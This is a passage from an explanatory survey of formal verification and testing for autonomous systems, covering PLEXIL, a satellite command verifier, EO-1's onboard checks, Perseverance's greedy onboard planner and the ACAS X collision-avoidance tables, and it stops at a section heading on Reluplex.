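Checking whether a particular plan is safe therefore requires further tools, and several groups built them on the formal rules. Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha (2010), in *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language*, rewrote the rules in Maude, a system that can execute such rules directly, so the language's definition became a working interpreter. Running plans on it exposed two mistakes in the original design. Some nodes took turns when they should have acted together, and some plans went into endless loops needlessly. The language's designers adopted fixes for both.

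PLEXIL5 adds a graphical interface and a model checker to the Maude version. In *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues (2012) tried it on a 252-line plan for a driver using cruise control while approaching a traffic light. To keep the search finite, they allowed only four speeds and measured distance and time in whole units. The specification was that the car must never be moving at the intersection while the light is red.

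The model checker found a case that broke this rule. The driver speeds up to get ahead of a merging car, sees the light turn yellow and takes a foot off the accelerator to roll to a stop. The cruise control is still on, so it holds the car's speed for one more cycle, and the driver then brakes too late. The violation occurs in only one of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions: whether there is merging traffic, whether the driver speeds up to get ahead of it, and whether the driver rolls to a stop.

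The result applies to a simplified road and to the outside events the user chose to model. PLEXIL5 also didn't support arrays or the part of PLEXIL that describes which resources a command needs. Rocha and colleagues left open how well the tool would handle large plans.

Biatek and colleagues instead translated plans into Java and ran them through Symbolic PathFinder, a NASA tool that executes a program on symbols in place of actual numbers. At each branch, it records which inputs lead each way and follows both. If every loop in a plan has a known limit, this covers every path and amounts to a proof. The loops in real-time plans usually have no limit, so the tool has to stop at a chosen depth and leaves anything deeper unchecked.

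Biatek and colleagues' version of SafeDrive produced 8,191 test cases at a depth of 25, which took the first translator 17 minutes and an improved one about five. A much larger plan, describing part of the International Space Station, exceeded the 20-minute limit at a depth of only 15. The improvements that helped with small plans made this one slower at a depth of 10, and they had not yet worked out why.

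This work exposed two more faults in the language itself. PLEXIL's conditions can be true, false or unknown, because a sensor may return no value. The translation of "if-then-else" mishandled "unknown", so a missing reading could leave the whole node stuck. The other fault was a missing rule in the core that let nodes run out of order, and one test case crashed NASA's own executive. The PLEXIL team fixed both faults.

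The language had already been through two rounds of formal analysis, but nobody had tried to prove that "if-then-else" does what its name suggests. A proof of determinism would not reveal that a plan can get stuck, because a plan that gets stuck in the same way every time is still deterministic.

PLEXIL's limits on plans are mostly inconveniences. In the 2006 definition, an author can't write the condition "every motor is below 50 degrees" and has to list the motors one by one. A command can't contain a calculation either, so the author must first store the result in a variable. The bigger restriction is that a plan can contain actions and conditions but not goals. If something happens that no node covers, the executive can't work out a response, as Remote Agent could, and has to get one from a separate planner.

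PLEXIL has mostly been used in demonstrations. The PLEXIL User's Guide lists a prototype rover, a drill that NASA tested in the Canadian Arctic as practice for Mars, a mock-up of a crew habitat and demonstrations for the space station. PLEXIL has also flown on drones. Engineers built it into the flight software of LADEE, a lunar orbiter, as an experiment that never went to space. A group of small satellites used it only in an early version of their software. Dalal (2019), in *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications*, says its wider use in universities, government and industry has also been in prototypes. The guide doesn't mention any spacecraft that PLEXIL has controlled in space, so there is little evidence of how much its clean definition helps on a real mission.

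### A checker for satellite commands

In *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, a French group (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposed a much smaller language and got a more definite answer in return. They started from how operators run Earth observation satellites. Four to eight times a day, the ground sends up a list of hundreds or thousands of commands, each with an exact time. Operators test the list thoroughly beforehand, because a bad command can make the satellite shut down everything non-essential and turn its solar panels to the Sun, and recovery may take days. This process doesn't allow quick reactions, such as dropping a picture when clouds move in.

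Under the proposal, the ground would send short requests such as "download this image", and software on the satellite would expand each into as many as eleven commands and fit them into the existing schedule. Doing this well is a hard optimisation problem, and Mussot and colleagues thought proving the optimiser safe would be very complex. They instead treat its output as untrusted and check every new command list with a small separate program, which they call a telecommand verifier. Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one, as in Bylander's planning language, and the team can later replace the optimiser without changing the verifier.

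The verifier uses a description of the satellite written in a purpose-built language, the Compact Satellite Model, which represents each piece of equipment as a machine with a few states. For example, a modulator, which prepares the radio signal for a download, can be off, on, or in a temporary state while it switches. Only a command can move it out of "off" or "on", and only the end of a fixed delay can move it out of a temporary state. At any moment it therefore has at most one next state for a given command, which makes the machine deterministic.

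Engineers can add two kinds of safety condition, guards and invariants. A guard must be true when a command arrives. For example, the amplifier must be on when the modulator receives the command to switch on. An invariant must stay true while the equipment is in a certain state. For example, the satellite's memory may be off when a request to clear a file arrives, but it must be on the whole time the file is being cleared.

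Here is a simplified download with invented times. At the start the amplifier and the memory's output are on, and the modulator is off.

| Cycle | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Command: modulator on | Modulator is off, amplifier is on |
| 32 | Modulator finishes switching on | None |
| 33 | Satellite starts reading out the image | Modulator and memory output are on |
| 43 | Reading ends | Both have stayed on since cycle 33 |
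| 44 | Command: modulator off | Modulator is on |

Every condition holds, so the verifier accepts the list. If the last command were moved from cycle 44 to cycle 40, the modulator would start switching off while the satellite was still reading out the image. The invariant would fail, and the verifier would reject the entire list. It would also reject the list if the amplifier were off at cycle 30. A second "modulator on" command while the modulator was already on would also be rejected, because the verifier treats any command that the current state doesn't provide for as an error.

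A given list of commands leads through at most one series of states, so the verifier can follow that series cycle by cycle and stop at the first violation, without having to search the satellite's state space. Some commands include a duration, such as the time needed to clear a large file, which in principle allows infinitely many transitions, but the verifier can handle these because each list gives specific durations.

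To turn the description into flight software, a tool translates each machine into Lustre, a language for control systems in which all parts of a program advance together on a common clock. A compiler then turns the Lustre into C. Mussot and colleagues had first tried to prove C code correct directly, but the conditions their tool generated were too complex. Three pages of satellite requirements became two pages in the new language and a few pages of Lustre, compared with several thousand lines of C. Nobody needs to read the C if the team uses one of the existing Lustre compilers that have been proved correct.

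Two steps still depend on people, although the abstract describes the verifier as provably correct. Someone has to compare the satellite description with the written requirements, which took a day. Someone also has to review the Lustre code, because the group hadn't proved its translator correct. The group therefore hadn't established soundness, though it had good reason to think it was close. It had tried the method only on the specification of AGATA, a laboratory platform for testing satellite autonomy.

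This language lacks much that a mission planner would want. A command list can't include a condition such as "if the picture is cloudy, delete it", so other software has to make that decision and submit a new list. Every delay in the description is exact, so it can't express that an operation takes between 10 and 15 seconds. If a device is slower than described, the satellite's actual states may no longer match those the verifier predicted.

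The description also leaves out where in memory an image is stored and the satellite's pointing angles. The verifier can forbid taking pictures while the satellite is in its Sun-pointing mode, but it can't determine whether a particular turn would sweep the camera across the Sun. Chien lists geometry and the mixture of continuous and discrete quantities among the things that space missions usually involve and formal methods handle poorly.

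### Checks generated from a planner's model

By 2004, the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1) was flying with onboard checks, some of them generated from its planner's model. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) prints parts of the model beside the code generated from it.

One constraint in the planner's model, for instance, required the data recorder to be in recording mode before the satellite calibrated its main imaging instrument. The generated script checked the recorder's mode just before the calibration, then started the instrument, waited for the planned time and stopped it. Another constraint limited the recorder to 63 files. Before each recording, a generated check added the number of new files to those already stored and blocked the recording if the total exceeded 63. The French command checker's language has no counters, so it could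 represent this limit only with a separate state for every possible number of files.

EO-1's executive checked each command immediately before running it, using the latest sensor readings, whereas the French verifier checks the whole list beforehand, using predicted states. Late checking accounts for what has happened on board, including unpredicted delays. But by then the satellite may have carried out part of a sequence that it can't finish.

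As with Remote Agent's plan checker, any mistake in the planner's model carried over into these checks. In Cichy and colleagues' calibration example, a constraint requires the instrument's cover to be closed, but according to the comment beside it, the cover must be open. The generated script has the same mismatch, though the error may be only in the comment.

The team also wrote a separate safety monitor for its ground tests, independently of the planner's and the executive's models. Like the French verifier, it fed the actual commands into state machines and looked for violations. Trying just two values for each test parameter would have taken about 68 billion runs of a few hours each, so the team tested variations on a typical week and simulated more than six years of operations in six months.

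Some mistakes still reached orbit, and *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that errors in the models were the most common cause of trouble in flight. In July 2004 the executive blocked a routine download because a rule checked the radio transceiver's voltage and current before the transceiver was switched on, when those readings are meaningless. The team had missed this because its test equipment had no transceiver and always supplied the "on" values. Another rule correctly kept the executive from erasing the stored images that day, because the download hadn't finished, and operators then downloaded them manually.

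In January 2005 the operators switched the transceiver on manually for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed the transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off, like the modulator in the French example. The next scheduled contact would have turned on a transceiver that was already on, so the planner detected a conflict and deleted that contact from the plan. It did not put the contact back even after the operators switched the transceiver off. In both cases the team solved the problem by removing the rule. In the second, the team judged that the satellite would be no less safe without it.

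## Perseverance's onboard planner: a deliberately simple scheduler

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 and followed timetables written on Earth for its first two and a half years. Since 5 October 2023, a program called the On Board Planner has set the rover's timetable. It solves a simpler problem than Remote Agent, which had to work out what activities a goal required. Perseverance's operators send a list of activities, and the planner mostly decides when each one runs.

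The planner replaced the master sequences used on all earlier Mars rover missions, according to Parjan and Gaines in *In OBP We Trust*. A master sequence is a list of commands that wake the rover, start each activity and put the rover back to sleep at fixed times. One sequence could cover several Martian days, or sols.

Operators had to set the fixed times cautiously. They can't predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold a motor will be, and an activity that overruns can make the rover cancel the next one and everything that depends on it. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), operators allowed enough time to keep this to fewer than one plan in a hundred.

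The drawback was wasted time. Parjan and Gaines report that activities on the Curiosity rover finished 28 per cent early on average, though Gaines and colleagues cite the same study for "more than 20%". If operators allow an hour to warm a motor before a drive and it is ready after 35 minutes, a rover on a master sequence still waits the other 25. It also stays awake while it waits, which drains the battery faster than the rover's generator can charge it.

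Under the new system, operators send a plan file that lists each activity's priority, expected duration, permitted start times, required resources and dependencies on other activities. The planner chooses the start times, decides when the rover sleeps and when to heat its mechanisms, and adds optional activities if there is enough time and energy. It can't invent an activity or change the commands inside one. For example, it can start a drive early, but human drivers plan the route. On a few drives since December 2025, an AI model has planned the route instead, as described in JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

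### Placing each activity once

The planner consists of a scheduler, which builds the timetable, and a controller, which carries it out. The scheduler works like this:

1. Take the highest-priority activity that it has not yet considered.
2. Start with the times at which operators allow the activity to begin. Remove any that would break a dependency, use equipment that another activity needs, or draw too much power.
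3. Check that the rover can heat the necessary parts beforehand and be awake for long enough without running the battery too low.
4. If a suitable time remains, place the activity there. If not, leave the activity out.
5. Move on to the next activity, without ever moving or deleting one already in the timetable.

To check the battery, the scheduler starts with a timetable in which the rover sleeps all sol and its battery charges. Each activity it adds requires the rover to be awake for a period, which lowers the predicted charge from then on. The charge must never fall below a set minimum and must be above a second limit when the next plan takes over.

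Perseverance's onboard planner uses a greedy algorithm. It schedules each activity without accounting for what later ones will need (no lookahead), and it can't undo a choice that turns out badly (no backtracking).

The scheduler can therefore miss a valid timetable. Suppose two one-hour activities both need the rover's camera mast. The higher-priority one may start at any time from 10:00 to noon, and the other must start between 10:00 and 10:15. By default, the scheduler places each activity as early as it can, so it puts the first at 10:00 and then has no room for the second. A backtracking scheduler would move the first activity to 11:00 to fit both. On Perseverance, the operators have to notice the problem and swap the priorities.

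In return, the scheduler needs only twenty placements to schedule twenty activities, which can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A backtracking search would rule out most of those orders without trying them, but nobody could predict how many it would try. Remote Agent's planner sometimes backtracked until it ran out of time.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives the formula the team used to estimate the scheduler's running time. For a fixed number of heating periods, its fastest-growing term is proportional to the cube of the number of activities. Doubling the activities from 20 to 40 therefore multiplies the estimated time by at most eight, while the number of ways to order them grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹.

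The controller makes smaller adjustments about once a second. If an activity ends early and the next one is allowed to start, the controller starts it. If a motor is colder than expected, the controller can extend the heating and delay the drive. When an activity has waited too long, the controller removes it from the timetable and the scheduler tries to reschedule it. The scheduler also runs again when the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or an activity ends much earlier or later than planned.

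### Limits set by the computer and limits set by checking

The rover's software team knew that the planner would waste some time and energy. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview*, Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) call it "not an optimal planner" and explain that they aimed to remove only the biggest inefficiencies.

The planner uses a greedy algorithm mainly because the rover's computer is slow. Its processor runs at 133 MHz, and the planner shares it with about 90 other programs. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) says that lookahead and backtracking were left out because of the computation they require, and acknowledges that this made the planner less complete.

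The same limit led to two other simplifications. The time needed to heat a motor depends on the temperature when heating begins, so the scheduler would ideally consider every possible start time. Instead, it divides the day into intervals of about ten minutes and assumes that the temperature stays constant within each. The scheduler also works on only part of the operators' list at a time, so in a plan of up to 100 activities, most may have to wait in a queue until others have finished.

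The team made heating start times easier to compute and check by replacing a root-finding method with a table. If heating that begins at time *s* takes *h(s)* minutes, the scheduler has to find an *s* for which *s* + *h(s)* = *t* to have a motor ready at time *t*. The root-finding method in an early version tried a value, measured the error and tried again. The number of attempts can vary, and some methods of this kind never settle on an answer. The table lists a starting time for each time a motor might be needed. If heating from 9:00 takes 60 minutes and heating from 10:00 takes 40, the table lists 9:00 as the starting time for a motor needed at 10:00, and 10:00 for one needed at 10:40. Looking up an entry always finishes in the same amount of time.

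Without root-finding, the team could show that the scheduler always finishes, because each part works on an input of limited size. Holzmann's rule that every loop must have a fixed bound relies on the same idea. Chien lists the termination argument among the project's informal methods, so it is weaker evidence than the machine-checked proofs about PLEXIL. It also shows only that the scheduler stops, not that its timetable is good.

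The team rejected another feature largely because it would have taken a lot of work to check. A scheduling run can take tens of seconds while the rover keeps working, so the start time of an activity placed five seconds ahead would pass before the new timetable was ready. The scheduler therefore can't place new activities in the commit window, a short period starting at the present, and it leaves activities already there to the controller.

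The team worked out how to predict the length of each run, which would have let the commit window shrink when only a few activities were left. Chien reports that the benefit did not justify the extra complexity, including the extra verification and validation. The version on Mars has a fixed window. When a run finishes early, the controller can recover some of the lost time by starting the next activity sooner.

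Other restrictions protect the rover from the planner's mistakes. The planner can look up when the rover is due to communicate with Earth, but it can't move or cancel those periods. EO-1's planner could, and it once deleted a contact it should have kept.

Perseverance's planner doesn't control the hardware directly. To perform an activity, it has the rover's existing sequencing software run commands written by operators. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the program that handles the same request from Earth, and that program checks that the rover won't sleep through a communication period. Lower-level programs resolve conflicts over equipment and monitor power, battery charge and temperature. JPL had built most of these protections to catch operators' mistakes. For the planner, it added monitors for the battery and for errors in the plan.

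These layers make the planner's correctness less critical. A poor timetable will usually mean a missed observation or some wasted energy, and a dangerous command should go through the same checks as one from a person. Correctness matters more for heating, because the planner is responsible for warming mechanisms that can be damaged if they move while cold. Gaines considers heating by far the most complicated part of the planner.

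Operators narrow the problem further by agreeing not to request certain activities. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) includes examples such as using most of the cameras only in daylight and never driving blind at midnight. Ruling out blind midnight drives greatly simplifies heating the wheels. These agreements limit the operating envelope without changing any code, but they work only as long as people keep to them.

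### Switch groups: giving the scheduler one choice back

A scheduler that never reconsiders a decision has trouble with requests such as "take the large picture if there is time, otherwise the small one". In *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling*, Agrawal, Chi and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to allow such requests without adding backtracking.

One example is a mosaic, a picture assembled from several frames. The rover can take a small mosaic in 100 seconds, a medium one in 200 or a large one in 400. These options form a switch group, from which the scheduler must choose exactly one. It should choose the largest mosaic that doesn't displace another mandatory activity. But the scheduler may reach the mosaic before it has placed other mandatory activities of lower priority, in which case it can't tell whether the large version will leave room for them.

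One solution is a guard, a limit that the team calculates before the plan runs. The team bases the time guard on a timetable that contains only the small mosaic. If the small mosaic ends at time *T* in that timetable, a larger mosaic lasting *d* seconds must start by *T* − *d*, so that it also ends by *T* and doesn't take time from anything that follows.

The alternative is to run the whole scheduler several times, starting with the large mosaic. If a mandatory activity no longer fits, the scheduler tries the medium one, and if that fails too, it returns to the small one. This imitates backtracking, but only for a single choice and with at most three runs for a group of three options.

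In an example with invented times, an earlier activity should end 600 seconds into the plan, and the small mosaic should then run until 700. The next mandatory activity can start between 700 and 900. Under the guard, the medium mosaic must start by 500 and the large one by 300.

| Earlier activity ends at | Guard allows | Repeated runs allow |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds, as predicted | Small | Medium, ending at 800 |
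| 550 seconds | Small | Medium, ending at 750 |
| 480 seconds | Medium, ending at 680 | Large, ending at 880 |

The guard is more cautious because it doesn't take into account that the next activity can wait until 900. Repeated runs make use of that slack, but they take up more of the rover's computing time. They also have to finish before the small mosaic enters the commit window. (The table ignores the time the scheduler itself needs.)

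A larger mosaic also uses more energy, and Agrawal and colleagues tried two guards to limit this. The fixed-point guard requires a certain battery charge at time *T*. The sol-wide guard reserves enough energy for the remaining activities. Suppose those activities will use 20 per cent of the battery, and the charge must be at least 45 per cent when the next plan takes over. The scheduler can choose a larger mosaic only if it leaves the battery at 65 per cent or more.

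To compare the methods, Agrawal and colleagues took eight typical sols, each with 20 to 40 activities, and made ten variants of each by adding a switch group. They simulated each of the 80 variants 20 times with different activity durations. They also ran a scheduler that received the actual durations in advance, to find the best result any method could achieve.

| Method | Mandatory activities dropped |
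|---|---|
| Always choose the large mosaic | About 1 every 4 sols |
| Always choose the medium mosaic | About 1 every 14 sols |
| Sol-wide guard with a looser time limit | About 1 every 10 sols |
| Fixed-point guard with a looser time limit | About 1 every 25 sols |
| Either guard with the strict time limit | None |
| Repeated runs, keeping the small mosaic once it is in the commit window | None |

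For comparison, an earlier study of rover operations found about one dropped mandatory activity every 90 sols. The looser time limit came from placing the small mosaic as late as possible when calculating the guard. This gave larger mosaics more room but sometimes pushed another activity out. Repeated runs also dropped activities when the scheduler removed a small mosaic from the commit window to keep trying for a larger one, then couldn't find a new place for the small one.

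Of the methods that dropped nothing, the sol-wide guard and one version of repeated runs came closest to the all-knowing scheduler. That version began its attempts 15 minutes before the small mosaic was due. Another version, which waited until the mosaic was next in line, often ran out of time.

The fixed-point guard did much worse because it checked the battery at a fixed clock time. When earlier activities finish ahead of schedule, the rover has done more work and used more energy by then. The guard then blocks a larger mosaic even though the rover is doing better than planned.

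These results came from favourable conditions. No simulated activity ran longer than predicted, each plan had only one switch group, and the guards did not account for the amount of data a picture produces. A method that dropped no activities in this test might still drop some on Mars.

JPL built switch groups into the rover's flight software, but *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists them among the features that the mission has not enabled and never will, along with activities that expand to use spare time, preferred start times, complex dependencies and pauses for radio contacts. According to Waldram, none of these features was useful enough to operators to justify the work it required, which included verification and validation as well as developing and rehearsing new procedures. The mission did enable optional activities, which provide another way to use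 spare time and energy.

### Testing the planner

The mission had hoped to start using the planner about 90 days after landing. It paused the work in April 2020, and most of the software testing took place in spring 2022. By the time the planner took over, Perseverance had completed most of its planned mission of one and a half Martian years. The delay helped the testers, who could use hundreds of sols of real plans and by then knew how the rover behaved on Mars.

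A small scheduler can still produce many timetables. Moffi and colleagues say the planner revises its timetable about 15 times per sol. If each revision had only two possible outcomes, there would be 32,768 possible sequences of revisions in one sol, and the actual outcomes depend on continuous quantities such as temperature and battery charge. The planner has about 45,000 lines of code, around 5 per cent of the rover's flight software.

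The team relied on tests more than proofs. Like other JPL flight software, the planner went through code reviews and static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it. Parjan and Gaines also mention model checking among the methods the rover's developers carried over from Curiosity. But apart from the argument that the scheduler always finishes, neither they nor Chien describes a proof about the timetables it produces.

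For the first release, the testers turned the planner's goals into 154 requirements and covered them with 32 groups of tests, which they called verification activities. They ran each test first on a quick simulation of the scheduler, then on the actual flight software in a simulated rover that ran six times faster than real time. A few tests needed a copy of the rover's computers because the simulation didn't represent heating accurately enough.

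One group of tests covered dependencies between activities. If activity D may start only when activity C has finished, and C can't run because its commands never reached the rover, then D can't run either. Operators can prevent this by letting D start once C has "finished or not been scheduled". The testers ran chains of four activities with both kinds of dependency, made some activities fail and others run too long, and compared the activities that still ran with their predictions.

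The tests also covered references to activities that don't exist. In one case, B could run only if X had *not* been scheduled, and the plan contained no activity called X. The specification required the planner to treat this condition as false, even though it seems true. This prevents a mistyped name from allowing an activity to run, but it may also block a harmless activity.

Like Remote Agent's testers, engineers had to read the results of each test and look for anything they couldn't explain. For each new version of the flight software, they repeated a large share of the tests by hand, which they hoped to automate later.

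Testing uncovered 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating. The team resolved all 57, some by changing the software and others by giving operators a workaround, such as a new flight rule. Each new flight rule adds work on the ground. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the mission had about 800 flight rules around the time of landing, and software could check only about 60 of them.

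The testers also reran in simulation plans that Perseverance had already carried out, this time with the planner in control. This showed how the planner would handle ordinary work and how much energy it might save. Chien notes that the team relied more on tests of individual functions and less on whole scenarios than EO-1's testers had.

Trials on Mars began in May 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added communication periods, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran a whole sol of real activities. In August, the team rehearsed the complete process with a nearly identical rover on Earth.

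Even then, the mission introduced the planner's capabilities in stages. The first release could start activities earlier or later but couldn't change their order. A second release, fully in use by May 2024, could also reorder activities within the operators' limits and include optional ones. Waldram says the mission prioritized lifting the first release's restrictions once operators trusted the planner, because those restrictions were limiting its benefits.

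### Results on Mars

By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. In that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres, took more than 105,000 images and collected eight rock cores, including the "Sapphire Canyon" sample, which may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. The scheduler had run 10,688 times by then. An average run took six seconds in its first year, compared with 50 to 90 minutes for Remote Agent's planner, which had a much harder problem to solve.

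The clearest early benefit was energy savings. On sols 942 and 947, within weeks of the changeover, the rover failed to collect rock samples. After each attempt, the planner shut it down instead of keeping it awake for the rest of the allotted time. According to Moffi and colleagues, this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge, and the rover could try again the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

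Starting drives earlier and letting them run longer added nearly 800 metres in roughly the first year, with up to 75 metres gained on a single drive. Perseverance drove about 13 kilometres under the planner up to January 2025, so the extra distance was around 6 per cent of that total.

The planner also improved some of the science. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best in a narrow range of temperatures. Master sequences often heated it too much, because operators had allowed for colder weather. The planner can start the heating later on a warm day and begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready. But because the range is narrow, SHERLOC tolerates little variation in its heating, so the team had to make special arrangements for it.

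Some of the energy still goes to waste. In the first few months, the rover had to discard about 20 per cent of what the planner saved because its battery was already near its limit. Operators' ground models are also still too conservative, and may show no energy left for another observation when there is some. Because optional activities don't count against the energy budget on the ground, operators get around this by marking the observation as optional and expecting the planner to fit it in. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities.

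Operators had to get used to the planner's simplicity. Hazelrig and colleagues write that people who expect it to reduce heating or time awake may be surprised by how "dumb" it is. Operators learned to assume that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even if a later start would use less energy. This rough rule lets them predict what the planner will probably do, whereas Remote Agent's developers couldn't always predict what their planner would do.

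In the first year of operation, the team filed five anomaly reports involving flaws in the planner's software. The rover lost an activity in two of those cases. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity, partly because of the software. In the other, it rejected a plan that had arrived by an unusual route.

Waldram's broader count, which includes the new tools and procedures on the ground, came to 25 of the mission's 159 reports by March 2025. Six involved failed activities, mostly because of heating. Some of the heating data that the planner relies on still needed manual review, which Waldram describes as prone to operator error. The mission went back to master sequences only for planned interruptions, such as the weeks when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and never because of these problems.

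Two articles from October 2026 describe the longer-term effect. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) cites a paper that found science productivity rose by more than 10 per cent. Most of the published evidence comes from the people who built the planner, and its effect is hard to separate from changes in the terrain and the mission's goals. But a gain of about that size is plausible, given how much time Curiosity's activities had left unused.

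## Aircraft collision avoidance: a narrow task with a learned component

A collision avoidance system has a much narrower task than Perseverance's planner. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, gives the pilot a short instruction. All large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, whose design dates from the late 1970s. The FAA led the development of its successor, ACAS X, which has one version for airliners and another, ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft.

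### A table computed in advance

The airliner version of ACAS X can give advice only about vertical speed, not about turning or slowing down. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) lists 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". There is also "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and a special advisory for encounters with several aircraft.

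The system chooses an advisory based on seven quantities: the horizontal distance between the aircraft, the speed and angle at which they approach each other, their height difference, their two vertical speeds, and the previous advisory. It uses a table of scores that the designers computed beforehand from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation for each possible action. A near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Each advisory carries a small penalty because needless alerts distract pilots.

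Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 10. If the chance of a near-collision is 1 in 5,000 without an advisory and 1 in 50,000 with "climb", the expected penalty is 2 points without an advisory and 10.2 with "climb", so ACAS X should issue no advisory. If the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the expected penalties are 100 and 20, so it should issue "climb". An optimisation program makes this comparison for every situation in the table, accounting for what could happen later in the encounter. In flight, the software only looks up the nearest entries, interpolates between them and makes a few corrections, for example near the ground.

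The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of the seven quantities. That is too many for a person to inspect, but the list is finite and has a simple structure, so a computer can go through all of it.

### Proving where an advisory is safe

No system can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them in time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the positions from which each advisory is safe, then compared the table with those positions.

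Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In their model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, then climbs at least that fast. This gives a lowest permitted path, and every other permitted path lies above it. Suppose the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level at a height *h* above the pilot's starting height. The advisory is safe if, at every time *t* from now on,

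|*r* − *vt*| > 500 or *p*(*t*) − *h* > 100,

where *r* is the horizontal distance in feet, *v* is the closing speed and *p*(*t*) is the height gained on the lowest path. In words, the intruder must always be more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below.

Suppose both aircraft start level at the same height and close at 800 feet per second. The climbing aircraft takes about three seconds to reach the required rate, gains 39 feet in that time, and then gains 25 feet per second. If the aircraft start 8,000 feet apart, they come within 500 feet horizontally after 9.4 seconds. By then the climbing aircraft has gained 196 feet, so the advisory is safe. If they start 4,000 feet apart, it has only 4.4 seconds to climb and gains 71 feet, so the advisory fails the test. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, even 8,000 feet is too close.

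Jeannin and colleagues wrote this model as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. In KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems, they proved that no near-collision can happen in the model as long as every advisory passes the test. The proof treats quantities such as the acceleration as symbols, so it still applies when the designers change those values or recompute the table. Because "at every time *t*" covers infinitely many moments, they also derived an equivalent formula that needs only ordinary arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two formulas to show how engineers can transfer a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

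The group then tested every combination in the table, apart from the advisory for several intruders. With an assumed three-second delay before the pilot reacts, 97.7 per cent of the points were either safe or had no available advisory that passed the test. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed although another would have passed.

In one of these counterexamples, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending equally fast. If both continued, they would pass safely. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the designers began to improve. They had also found this kind of behaviour independently, through simulation.

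Many of the counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, whereas the original test assumed that the pilot would follow the first one forever. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin and colleagues therefore verified a second test, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near-collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot reacts.

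The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and that the sensors are perfect. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the assumptions about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because real aircraft are rarely exactly at a point in the table. Interpolating between points can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

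### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu can advise an unmanned aircraft to turn. Its horizontal table has five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that removing points where the scores changed little reduced the table to 120 million points and just over two gigabytes. That was still too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues thought anything under 120 megabytes would fit. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

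Researchers trained a neural network to approximate the scores in the table. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the table's scores. The trained network takes up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space the table needed.

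Small errors in the scores can change the advice, because the best two advisories often score almost the same. When trained the usual way, by minimising squared error, the network gave the same advisory as the table in only 72 to 74 per cent of the cases that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that could change which advisory came first, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which the researchers attribute to its smoother scores.

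Compressing the table into a network made verification harder. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but they can't test a network at every point in a continuous input space.

### What Reluplex proved

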